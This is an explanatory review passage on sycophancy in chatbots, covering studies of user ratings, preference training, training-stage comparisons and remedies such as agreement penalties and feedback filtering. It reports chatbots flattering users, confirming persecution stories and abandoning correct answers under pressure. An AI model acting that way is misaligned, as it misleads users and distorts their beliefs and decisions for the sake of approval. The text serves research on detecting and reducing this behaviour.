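Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how real users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rated conversations that might distort their beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In some, the chatbot confirmed stories of persecution. In others, it wrote whole messages to romantic partners, which users appeared to send unchanged. Conversations where this risk was moderate or severe received more thumbs-up than the baseline. Severe cases were rare, with even the most common type occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

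Some of those thumbs-up are responses to flattery, and others may reflect relief at not having to decide. The data are observational, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer. None of these studies isolates the effect of kindness towards the chatbot on ratings. They mostly show people sincerely approving of something that may not be good for them.

Complaints may be more useful than praise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected users' criticisms from real conversations and had language models revise the criticised answers with or without seeing the criticism. A larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without, and a smaller model in 53% and 26%. Another language model judged whether the problems were fixed, but on these conversations it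 agreed only weakly with a human check, so the exact rates are uncertain. Training on such feedback is harder. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports gains on one benchmark but none on a more difficult one.

### Whether preference training causes sycophancy

Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Its three benchmarks measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice.

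Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sycophancy fell in four others and did not change in one. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of earlier training data matters more than human preferences.

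The result covers three fairly small models trained on preferred and rejected answers. It doesn't show the effect of adding live thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did. It also fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues better than it first appears to. In their formula, the change in sycophancy depends on which answers the reward model favours, so preference training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. The change is also small if the model almost always or almost never agreed with the user before this training.

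The answer depends partly on what researchers count as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even models that had only been pre-trained shifted towards that claim, and more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the user objected to a model's answer, these pre-trained models mostly kept it, but every later version changed its answer more often. The later versions include models from the supervised fine-tuning stage, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences either.

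Yao and colleagues warn that counting how often a model changes its answer can be a misleading measure of sycophancy. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim reduces that answer's lead over the alternative by more than the original lead. If a claim reduces the correct answer's lead by 1.5 on a log-odds scale, a model that started with a lead of 1 changes its answer and one that started with a lead of 2 does not, though the claim influenced both equally. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore make it look less sycophantic without reducing the user's influence.

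### Remedies and their evidence

Third-party raters have no conversation partner to be kind to, but they can still have other reasons to prefer flattery. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that people who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models than independent annotators do, because a person who holds a false belief will like an answer that agrees with it. An independent annotator may hold the same false belief, or may choose the gentler answer for the user's sake.

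A language model can serve as the third party, but it may fail to account for what the user knew. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out the real conversations in which only the revision made with the user's criticism fixed the problem. An automated judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Replacing users with such a judge would discard many of their valid corrections.

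A more limited step is to filter users' reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It treats thanks for effort, sarcasm and silence as unclear. This addresses reactions meant to be kind to the chatbot, but praise from a user who sincerely enjoyed being flattered would still pass the filter.

Separate scores for correctness and manner let the developer decide how much manner should count. If the more correct answer leads by 0.5 on correctness and the warmer one leads by 0.8 on manner, the warmer one wins only when manner has more than 0.625 times the weight of correctness. This approach has limits, because in the Meta experiment even a weight of 0.1 on hearts reduced helpfulness somewhat. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only among answers that score highly on helpfulness, but they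 left this for future work. STAR has a similar order of steps.

Another option is to penalise agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with false beliefs is to subtract

λ = max(0, (1/η) · ln(m₁/m₀))

from the reward of each agreeing answer, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(ηr) for agreeing and correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.3 too much, λ is 0.3. They did not test this exact correction, but cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when users only hint at their beliefs. It also only holds sycophancy at its earlier level, which Yang and colleagues found to be high already.

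Reward models can also allow for differences between trainers. Suppose half of them add 0.8 for warmth and the other half add nothing. The better answer from the first example then wins 52% of comparisons, and an ordinary reward model scores the two answers almost equally. A model with a separate warmth weight for each group would estimate that one group's weight is 0.8 higher. As with scores, this method would not detect a bias that both groups share. None of the studies here tests such a model against sycophancy.

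To measure a bias that trainers share, a developer could include pairs of answers of known quality, such as a plain and a warm version of the same correct answer. If trainers choose the warm version 69% of the time, the warm tone raises its log-odds of being chosen by about 0.8.

For mathematics and code, a program can check answers without human judgment. This keeps social goals out of that part of the reward, but doesn't necessarily make a chatbot less sycophantic elsewhere, because the program doesn't penalise it for echoing a user's politics. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied had a further stage of training on checkable answers. Sycophancy rose in five of the six comparisons, mostly only slightly, though one model's agreement with users' opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5%.

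After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block the release of models that show it, even when trials with users go well. These tests could catch sycophancy that remains after training, provided they don't rely on the same human approval used in training.

### Warmth that users rightly value

Some of these remedies treat the 0.8 for a warm tone as an error. A user might object that warmth is part of what makes an answer good. Someone who asks about a frightening diagnosis may understand a gentle answer better and be more willing to act on it. Han and colleagues make the related argument that annotators' guidelines may not reflect what everyday users care about.

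Users disagree about whether ChatGPT's validation helps them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined posts about ChatGPT. Some people described its validation as therapeutic and credited it with improving their lives. Others found its feedback meaningless because it praised everything, and lost confidence in their own work when they realised it had flattered them.

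People's ratings of a chatbot also depend on how much validation it gives. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people trusted a chatbot more and thought it more competent when its answers were neutral or affirming rather than critical. Both ratings fell when the answers became sycophantic, and in most conditions the chatbot also seemed less warm.

Warmth need not conflict with accuracy. In the example, an answer with the better content and the warm tone would be worth 1.8 and would beat the warm but worse answer 62% of the time. Optimisation would then favour the best answer, if the chatbot ever wrote it. Warmth and accuracy do conflict when warmth means agreeing with something false, because no answer can both endorse a mistake and correct it.

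Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate in practice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training also made models more sycophantic, even though the instructions for making answers warmer said to keep every factual detail the same. A developer who wants a kind chatbot therefore has to check its accuracy separately, especially when the user is upset or mistaken.
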